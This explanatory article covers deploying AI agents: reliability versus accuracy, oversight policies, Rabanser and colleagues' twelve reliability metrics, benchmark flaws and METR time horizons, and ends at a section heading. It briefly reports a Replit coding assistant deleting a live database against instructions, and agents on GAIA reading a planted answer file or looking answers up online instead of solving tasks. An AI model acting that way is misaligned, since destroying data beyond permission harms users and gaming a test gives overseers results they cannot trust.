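# Deploying AI agents: reliability, readiness and the division of work between people and agents

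## What has to be decided when an AI agent is put to work?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. On each pass, the model receives the current state of the task and either writes a message or calls a tool, for example to query a database, edit a file or make a payment. The result of the call becomes input for the next pass, and the loop continues until the model ends the task or hands it to a person. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, whether or not it developed the model.

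The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their language model does not control how the work proceeds.

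For a deployer, the important difference between a chatbot and an agent is when a person sees the output. Someone reads a chatbot's text before anything else happens. If an employee asks a chatbot whether an order qualifies for a refund and the answer is wrong, she can doubt it, ask again or look up the rule. An agent with access to the payment system may have paid the refund before she can do any of this. Computer Weekly, reporting on Singapore's 2026 guidance for agents, wrote that agents differ from systems that only generate content because they can, for example, update customer databases and make payments without direct human intervention.

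Having a person read an agent's output protects the deployer only if that person can recognise an error and has the job of stopping it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey, but the airline's rules allowed no such claim after travel. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. The customer had read the chatbot's answer before acting on it, but he had no reason to know that it was wrong.

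### An agent for refunds

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a week. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks it against the refund rules, and then pays, declines or passes the request to an employee. It gets 90% of requests right, which leaves 100 errors in an average week. These might be small payments made a day after the deadline, but they might also include refusals of money the retailer owed, or a large payment to someone who never bought anything.

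The retailer has to decide how reliable the work must be. That depends on what each kind of error costs, who bears the cost and how easily staff can undo the error. Staff can still pay a wrongly declined customer who complains, but they probably can't recover money paid to a fraudster. The decision also depends on how often the staff who handled refunds before made mistakes.

The retailer must also decide whether the agent is ready for this particular task. The 90% figure depends on which requests were tested and what counted as a right answer. If the requests came from a public benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks), the figure may not carry over to this retailer's customers and rules. Even a sound test covers only part of readiness. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) separates evaluation, which measures behaviour under test, from compliance with law and internal rules, and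 both from governance, which means that the organisation has people who own, approve, monitor and answer for the agent.

Finally, the retailer has to decide who does each step and who checks it. A refund involves identifying the customer, finding the order, interpreting the rule, setting the amount and sending the money, and a person could take over or approve any of these.

None of the three can be settled without the others. If the retailer insists that 98% of refunds come out right, the agent is not ready to work by itself, but it might be ready if staff check the right 200 requests each week. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that is right on 80% of cases. Its readiness depends on whether the deployer can find the 20% it gets wrong, send them to a person, and afford to do so.

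### Reliability and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly, averaged over tasks. Reliability is an older idea from engineering. The standard definition for software, given by Lyu in the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996), is the probability of operation without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, also separates the two, defining reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure over a given interval and under given conditions, and accuracy as closeness to the true value.

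The refund agent shows how much the two can differ. Lyu allows the period to be a number of transactions, so here it is a number of requests, and any wrong decision counts as a failure. If each request independently has a 10% chance of error, the probability of handling *n* requests without a failure is 0.9ⁿ. That is about 35% for ten requests and effectively zero for the full week of 1,000. Course notes on the University of Washington's *Software reliability* page illustrate the definition with a system that has a reliability of 0.96 over one week of use by an expert. To match that, the refund agent could make only about one error in 24,500 requests.

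Now suppose a different agent handles every request correctly in nine weeks out of ten, but gets all 1,000 wrong in the tenth because a supplier has changed the format of the order database. Its accuracy over the ten weeks is also 90%, but a week picked at random has a 90% chance of passing without a failure. Neither agent is clearly better to employ. The second has a terrible week, but staff would notice within hours and could switch it off, while the first makes about a hundred errors every week that look like ordinary decisions.

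Few retailers would demand weeks with no error of any kind, and the definition does not require them to. Lyu notes that users may sort failures by severity, as catastrophic, major or minor. The retailer could define a failure as a payment of more than $500 to someone not entitled to it. If that happens once in 10,000 requests, the chance of a week without one is about 90%. This figure is unrelated to the agent's 90% accuracy. A severe failure this rare would barely change the average, so an average is a poor guide to tail risk, the risk from rare but severe failures.

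The "specified environment" needs as much care. Reliability engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, which lists the operations a system will perform and the probability of each. Suppose 80% of the retailer's requests are simple returns, of which the agent gets 95% right, and 20% are disputes, of which it gets 70% right. Together these give the overall accuracy of 90%. If disputes rise to 40% of requests after the holidays, the same agent's accuracy drops to 85%.

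Researchers disagree about how much of this older framework applies to agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that its central terms are still too loosely defined for the formula to apply directly. It is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach a correct result unsafely. An agent may also encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues instead measure twelve properties of behaviour. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident that the established methods will work for agents once engineers reinterpret some of the terms. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold if the deployer changes the model, the instructions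 or a tool.

The disagreement causes the most trouble for general-purpose agents. It is less of a problem for a retailer whose agent has a single task, because the retailer can write down what a wrong refund is, count the kinds of request it receives, and test the agent again after each change.

### Augmentation and automation

The consequences of an agent's error depend on whether a person reviews and approves its output before it takes effect. In augmentation a person does this, while in automation the output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues give coding assistants as an example of augmentation and customer-service chatbots as an example of automation. They think augmentation helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their errors. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable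 when it works alone.

Under augmentation, the refund agent drafts 1,000 decisions a week and an employee approves or corrects each one. If each check takes two minutes, that is about 33 hours of work, close to a full-time job. If handling a request from scratch takes six minutes, the same workload would take 100 hours, so even an agent that is wrong one time in ten saves a good deal of labour. Under automation, nobody spends those 33 hours checking, and 100 wrong decisions a week reach customers.

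The argument depends largely on the agent's errors being unpredictable. An agent that made errors only on disputed deliveries, for example, could handle everything else alone. Augmentation protects against errors only to the extent that the employee catches them, and this has to be tested because she could click "approve" without noticing an error.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent may have the capability to do something without having permission to do it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's service agent that must pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor and verify a caller's identity before opening an account. If the retailer adopted the same rules, its agent would have to pass a $2,000 refund to a supervisor, even if it could work out the refund itself and the payment system would accept the instruction.

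An agent can also be permitted to do more than it is capable of doing well, as when a deployer lets it settle warranty disputes even though it gets half of them wrong. How much an agent is permitted to do is a choice, which designers often express as a level of autonomy.

Permissions affect which decisions count as right in the 90% figure. In one of the airline examples, the agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gives a booking reference unprompted. The caller is the account holder and no harm follows, but somebody who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut. If the refund agent skipped the identity check in 50 of its 900 correct decisions, a retailer that treats the check as part of the job would put its accuracy at 85%. In Chatrath and colleagues' evaluation method, each deployer states beforehand whether success requires only a correct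 result or also a proper procedure.

Deployers also have to decide where to enforce a limit. Writing it into the agent's instructions is easiest but gives weak protection. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding assistant made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Pan and colleagues want deployers to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and to restrict its access as if it were an untrusted account, with checks in separate software that the agent cannot override. For the retailer, this means a payment system that rejects any refund above $500 unless a supervisor has approved it, whatever the agent outputs.

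### The agent together with its reviewers

Most of the retailer's options lie between checking everything and checking nothing. An oversight policy is a rule for when a person reviews, approves, corrects or takes over an agent's work. For example, staff might approve every refund above $500, or review the 200 requests on which the agent reports the lowest confidence. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, include interventions during the work as well as after it. A person may answer a question from the agent, order a second attempt or finish the task herself.

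Once there is an oversight policy, two different reliabilities are in play, that of the agent alone and that of the agent and its reviewers together. Customers experience only the latter. Suppose that staff review 200 of the 1,000 refund requests and get every one of them right:

- If they pick the 200 at random, they will meet about 20 of the 100 errors, and 920 requests end up right.
- If some signal steers 80 of the 100 errors into their pile, 980 end up right.
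- If the signal is as good but the staff get only 80% of their pile right, the total falls to 940.

The agent's own accuracy is 90% in all three cases. Reliability can also fail in the interaction between agent and person. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a model that presents it as current and a technician who accepts it. The repair is wrong, although no single part appears to have failed when examined alone.

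Chatrath and colleagues define the reliability of the combined system under an oversight policy as the expected share of cases that end in success. This is an average, closer to accuracy than to Lyu's probability of a failure-free period. A deployer who reads "reliability" in a report on agents needs to find out which of the two it means. Chatrath and colleagues then look for the cheapest oversight policy π whose reliability *R*(π) reaches a stated target *Y*. That is, they minimise the policy's cost *C*(π) subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*. If no candidate policy reaches *Y*, the agent does not qualify at that target.

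Their trial of the method, on audits of patient records, shows why accuracy alone is a poor basis for the decision. Two agents had almost the same accuracy without help, 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the slightly more accurate agent needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and the other needed 29.6%. With 1,000 cases a week, the less accurate agent would therefore need 96 fewer reviews each week.

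An oversight policy is distinct from company policy and public policy, though one request can involve all three. For example, a customer asks for a $600 refund 34 days after purchase. Company policy, the retailer's own business rules, limits returns to 30 days. The oversight policy sends the request to a supervisor because the sum exceeds $500. Public policy consists of the laws that bind the retailer and the official guidance that advises it. A consumer statute might entitle the customer to a refund for faulty goods even after 30 days. Public policy also includes guidance for deployers of agents, such as the framework that Singapore's government announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The retailer can rewrite its oversight policy in an afternoon, and may want to do so whenever it learns something new about where the agent goes wrong.

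## How is an agent's reliability measured, and has it improved?

Two refund agents can each get 90% of requests right but be very different to work with. Suppose the retailer runs each of ten test requests many times. The steady agent always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. The erratic agent succeeds nine times in ten on every request. A test that ran each request only once would score both at about 90%.

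Running each task several times distinguishes a steady agent, which always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, from an erratic one, which has a 90% chance of success on every attempt. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed, each averaged over tasks. With five attempts, the steady agent scores 0.90 on both measures, while the erratic agent scores 0.99999 on pass@5 but only 0.9⁵, or 0.59, on pass^5. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate five versions of some code and keep the one that passes its tests. Pass^k is the better guide for a retailer whose agent handles refunds, because the retailer pays each refund only once.

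Outcome consistency measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. It is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly between success and failure. The steady agent scores 1.0 and the erratic agent 0.64. Unlike pass^k, this measure does not distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, so an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.0.

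The retailer would probably prefer the steady agent, because staff could take over the one kind of request it gets wrong.

### Twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacture and process control, and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their work is broader than the earlier *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), which combined pass^k with altered tasks and simulated infrastructure faults.

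Consistency has four metrics. One compares the outcomes of repeated runs of a task, and two compare the agent's actions. Of these two, the first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other. The fourth metric measures how much the use of resources such as money and time varies. It divides the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averages these ratios, and converts the average *v* into a score of e⁻ᵛ, so an average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61. Large swings in resource use make budgeting difficult. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request.

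The three robustness metrics all take the same form:

*R* = min(accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

The changed conditions are tool faults, different data and tool formats, and reworded instructions. Each score is a ratio, so an agent that drops from 90% to 81% gets the same 0.90 as one that drops from 20% to 18%.

Predictability is how well the confidence an agent states after finishing a task indicates whether it succeeded. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. To measure it, researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The Brier score, which combines both, is 1 minus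 the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

If the agent states 90% confidence on all 1,000 refund requests and gets 900 right, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 and staff can't tell from its confidence which 100 are wrong. If it states 95% on every correct decision and 30% on every wrong one, its calibration falls slightly, to 0.925, but its discrimination is 1.0 and staff could find every error.

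Safety, in the narrow sense used here, concerns broken rules and how much harm they could do. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. Harm severity looks only at the remaining tasks, weights the worst violation in each at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracts the average from 1. The two combine as

*R*(safety) = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected weight.

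The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, predictability is the Brier score alone, and robustness is the average of its three metrics.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster, and they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. Their safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks, and none in the rest, scores 0.99, so the retailer would have to look at the individual violations.

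For agents that keep a memory or act on outside systems, Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability to these four dimensions. These mean, roughly, whether people can repair the damage after a failure and whether they can keep the agent under control. They also want confidence scored against the soundness of the process as well as the final answer. A refund agent that was sure of a correct payment but had skipped the identity check would score lower.

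### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. An answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer. The team used 165 of these questions. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent exchanges messages with a customer played by a language model, and reads and edits a database under the company's rules. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

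The protocol calls for five runs of each task. The team set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each instruction five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the team changed field names and date formats, or injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's work for broken rules.

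Accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability rose much less. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy averaged over both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares an early model with two later ones, using the university's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and its GAIA page, *Benchmark*.

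| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
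| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Calibration has improved on both benchmarks. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench for these models but has barely changed on GAIA, where some recent models have got worse. Even on τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest stated confidence did no better than setting tasks aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a reason for a retailer to be wary of using an agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds to send to staff.

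Agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats but less well with reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench has few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading has limited effect. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead to an entirely different web search. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action on repeated runs but take them in a different order.

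Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its runs vary more. Models with extended reasoning were generally more reliable than those without, although here too accuracy had improved faster than reliability.

Of the reliability measures in the table, compliance improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in about 64% of τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. The most common violation across all models was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund. At GPT-5.5's rate, the retailer's agent would break rules in 64 of its 1,000 weekly requests.

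### How much of the lag comes from the scoring

"Reliability lags accuracy" compares two scales that behave differently. Several of Rabanser and colleagues' metrics depend on raw accuracy by construction, although they describe the metrics as independent of it.

Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84, as high as any agent's, but it answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly. Most of its consistency comes from failing the same questions every time. An agent with that accuracy cannot score below 0.55, however its successes are distributed, whereas an agent with GPT-5.5's accuracy of 62.8% can score as low as 0.07. Any model that improves from failing nearly every task to solving most of them passes through a range of accuracy where mixed results are much more likely. This may explain part of the finding about larger models, because the small models in the study were also mostly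 the less accurate ones.

Above 50% accuracy, however, further gains in accuracy make high consistency easier to reach. This is consistent with a result from several of the same researchers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which the agent reproduces published research from its code and data. The agents' average success rate was 93%, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, though the sample was small.

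Predictability depends on accuracy too. If an agent always claims 100% confidence, its calibration score and its Brier score both equal its accuracy. Such an agent would seem better calibrated each time its developer made it more accurate, even though its stated confidence never changed. The third-ranked agent on Princeton University's tracker comes close to this, with an accuracy of 80.0%, a calibration score of 0.80, a Brier score of 0.81 and a discrimination score of 0.54. Other models' calibration has really improved. GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 for calibration while getting only a third of the GAIA questions right. If it had always claimed 100% confidence, it would have scored about 0.33.

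If discrimination replaces the Brier score in the overall average, the 15 agents' scores range from about 0.73 to 0.84, an even narrower band, and the third-ranked agent drops to a tie for eighth place. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, complains more generally that equal weights are a default with no guidance behind them. A bank, for example, would care far more about harmful errors than about variable running costs. The reviewer also asks whether some of the twelve metrics overlap, in which case the average would count the same property twice.

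A different measure makes reliability appear to have kept pace with accuracy. The published τ-bench scores can be used to calculate pass^3, the chance that an agent succeeds in all three of three attempts at a task. It was between 4% and 12% for Claude 3 Haiku, between 46% and 50% for GPT-5.2, and between 69% and 73% for GPT-5.5. The gain from the oldest to the newest model is roughly 60 percentage points, about the same as the gain in accuracy. By this measure, reliability has improved enormously for someone who wants refunds to come out right every time, but not for someone who wants to know in advance which refunds will go wrong.

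Accuracy and reliability can also be compared by how far each falls short of a perfect score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 74%, and the gap between the overall reliability score and 1 fell by 63%. On GAIA, the falls were 57% and 32%. Measured this way, reliability's lag behind accuracy is small on τ-bench but still substantial on GAIA.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated some of this in *New Paper*, an essay that accompanied the preprint. They concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. They also point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think the step from 90% to 99%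 will be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

They argue that accuracy makes reliability irrelevant only when it is nearly perfect. For agents working alone where the stakes are high, they put the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%. In that range, the refund agent would make from one error a week to one every two years. At 90% accuracy, the pattern of its errors still matters a great deal.

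### Faults in the measurements

Four readers reported a mistake in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. Princeton University's *Methodology* gives the earlier version, which divided the sample variance of the runs by *p*(1 − *p*). With *K* runs, the sample variance of pass-or-fail results is *K*/(*K* − 1) times *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio exceeded 1 whenever the runs disagreed. The score then became negative, and the software reset it to zero. A task with four successes in five runs and a task with three in five both scored zero. The corrected formula gives these tasks 0.36 and 0.04. The preprint's scores ranged from 30% to 75%, and the tracker's now range from 0.55 to 0.87, but the set of models and the test software have also changed.

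A smaller problem remains after the correction, because chance agreement among only five runs raises the score. A task on which an agent succeeds half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2. The erratic refund agent would average 0.71 instead of 0.64. Princeton University says it wants to describe the runs it observed, but a deployer needs to estimate how the agent will behave next month, and for that purpose the scores are somewhat too high.

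τ-bench may also have been run fewer than the five times the protocol specifies. The accuracies of 20.5%, 60.3% and 79.5% correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of 26 tasks. No whole number of successes in 130 attempts, the total for five runs, rounds to any of these percentages. The reconstruction of pass^3 above assumes three runs. On the same assumption, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five, so the apparent progress in outcome consistency on this benchmark over two years is a difference of two tasks.

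Temperature settings may also have skewed the comparison. Users can't change the temperature of models with extended reasoning, so Rabanser and colleagues left those at their providers' defaults and ran the others at zero. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, and randomness from the default settings could have made them look less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that running the others at zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best.

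On GAIA, agents could get the answers without solving the tasks. A folder they could open held a file with the correct answer, and file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of GAIA and looked the answer up. For the final version, the team removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common copies. It also repaired faults that had held agents back, including one that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* records a similar problem on another benchmark. In December 2025 the university withdrew another agent's results because its scaffold contained examples from the test.

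Looking up answers raises an agent's reliability scores as well as its accuracy, because an agent that finds the same website on every run is consistent and its confidence is well founded. Errors in an answer key lower reliability scores. Predictability was better for almost every agent on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks than on the full benchmark, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

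The high scores for coping with faults come from a mild test. According to the published procedure, the test software injected faults into 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of all calls would have reached the agent as failures. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran a harsher test of three models on general tasks, in which each call to a simulated service had up to a 60% chance of an error or a delay of a few seconds. As that chance rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 hardly changed but pass^3 fell sharply. The gap between them for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, widened from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. A fault score near 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be reliable for a retailer whose payment service is often overloaded.

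Each benchmark had a single scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can change results substantially. When Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench, it solved 94.9% of tasks with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% with one built for the benchmark. Agents can also be overconfident in one setup and underconfident in another. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence on τ-bench, but with the Codex scaffold on CORE-Bench, the five agents succeeded 93% of the time and stated an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence fell as tool errors increased, even though tool errors did not correlate with failure, and no agent's confidence separated successes from failures better than guessing. A deployer would have to repeat the measurements with its own scaffold.

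The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's reading of each record, and PREreview's reviewer objects that nobody has established how reliably it assesses harm. The conversion of its ratings into final weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the scoring counts anything up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. This probably contributes to the finding that most violations were of low or moderate severity.

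*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that flaws in an evaluation multiply. For illustration, an evaluation that loses 30% of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through poor judging would keep 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this formula as a heuristic. The evidence for the individual flaws is firmer. An earlier review of ten agent benchmarks, which Caban cites, found flawed tasks in seven of them, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks. That can happen when the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. In another experiment, on τ-bench's retail tasks, replacing one simulated customer with another changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.

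Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement between judges that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field. The criticism applies to the safety scores of Rabanser and colleagues. It applies less to their accuracy and consistency scores because fixed rules determine those, though a fixed rule can still mark answers against a wrong key.

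Deployers would most like to know whether the scores predict trouble in real use. Rabanser and colleagues match their metrics to known incidents, such as the Replit assistant's deletion of a live database, and conclude that testing could have exposed each weakness beforehand, but they drew these connections after the fact. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies how reliability changes with task length, calls their work a theoretical treatment without validation at scale. That seems harsh for an experiment with 15 models, but it used only two benchmarks, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

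### Newer models

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the models in the preprint. Princeton University reports that all four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, with small gains in reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA, it judges GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. In its own table, though, GPT-5.5 scores 0.79, against 0.72 for GPT-5.2. Most of that difference comes from GPT-5.2's unusually low score of 0.62 for coping with faults. Consistency and predictability each rose by 0.02.

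The tracker includes no model released after May 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 had not yet been evaluated. The two-year trend therefore doesn't establish how reliable the newest agents are.

Results on other tasks also show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 52%, and only about 60% under the most generous scoring. Toloka used its own tasks, and it has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells data for training and testing AI. A retailer can run the same kind of test on past refund requests whose correct outcome it already knows. The number of repetitions matters there too, because if the erratic agent handled a request three times, all three runs would agree about 73% of the time, and the agent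 would look consistent on that request when it isn't.

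## How does reliability change as tasks get longer?

Suppose each step in a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the whole task fails if any step fails. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 97.9% of the time will complete about 90% of five-step refunds correctly, but only about 35% of tasks with 50 such steps.

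Reliability falls steeply as tasks get longer, even for an accurate agent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Errors compound like this only within a task. The retailer's 1,000 weekly requests count as 1,000 short tasks, not one long one, because a mistake on one customer's refund doesn't affect the next customer's.

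### A constant rate of failure

Steps are hard to count, since one agent may do in a single tool call what another does in ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses time instead. He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

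*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's together.

If simple returns take the retailer's staff three minutes and disputes take 18, a half-life of 36 minutes predicts a success rate of 94% on simple returns and 71% on disputes. These are close to the refund agent's rates of 95% and 70%.

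Under the model, the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate *q* is *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. This length is 0.32 of the half-life for 80% success, about a seventh for 90%, and about a seventieth for 99%. The refund agent would reach 99% only on requests that take a person about half a minute or less.

### METR's measurements

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most of the researchers worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the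 successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

If Ord's model is right, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. This prediction can be tested on three models that METR measured on its original set of tasks. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The series of forum posts *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5.

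| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is within the margin of error, but the one for Opus 4.5 is more than three times too long.

Some of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve. METR reads both horizons off a single curve, so a few failures on short tasks, perhaps because the tasks are broken, can flatten the curve and push the horizons apart. Regularisation also tends to flatten such curves, and in March 2026, after publishing these figures, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation. The 50% horizon was also uncertain, with an upper limit of over 20 hours for Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder, METR attributed this to limited data.

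Differences between tasks could explain the whole gap. Suppose that at every length, 40% of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The agent would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take 27 minutes and 50% of those that take 4 hours 49 minutes. These match the values measured for Opus 4.5, even though the failure rate within each task is constant.

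In METR's data, GPT-5's reliability varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. A deployer whose tasks resemble those GPT-5 always completed could therefore do much better than a 50% horizon suggests.

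### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

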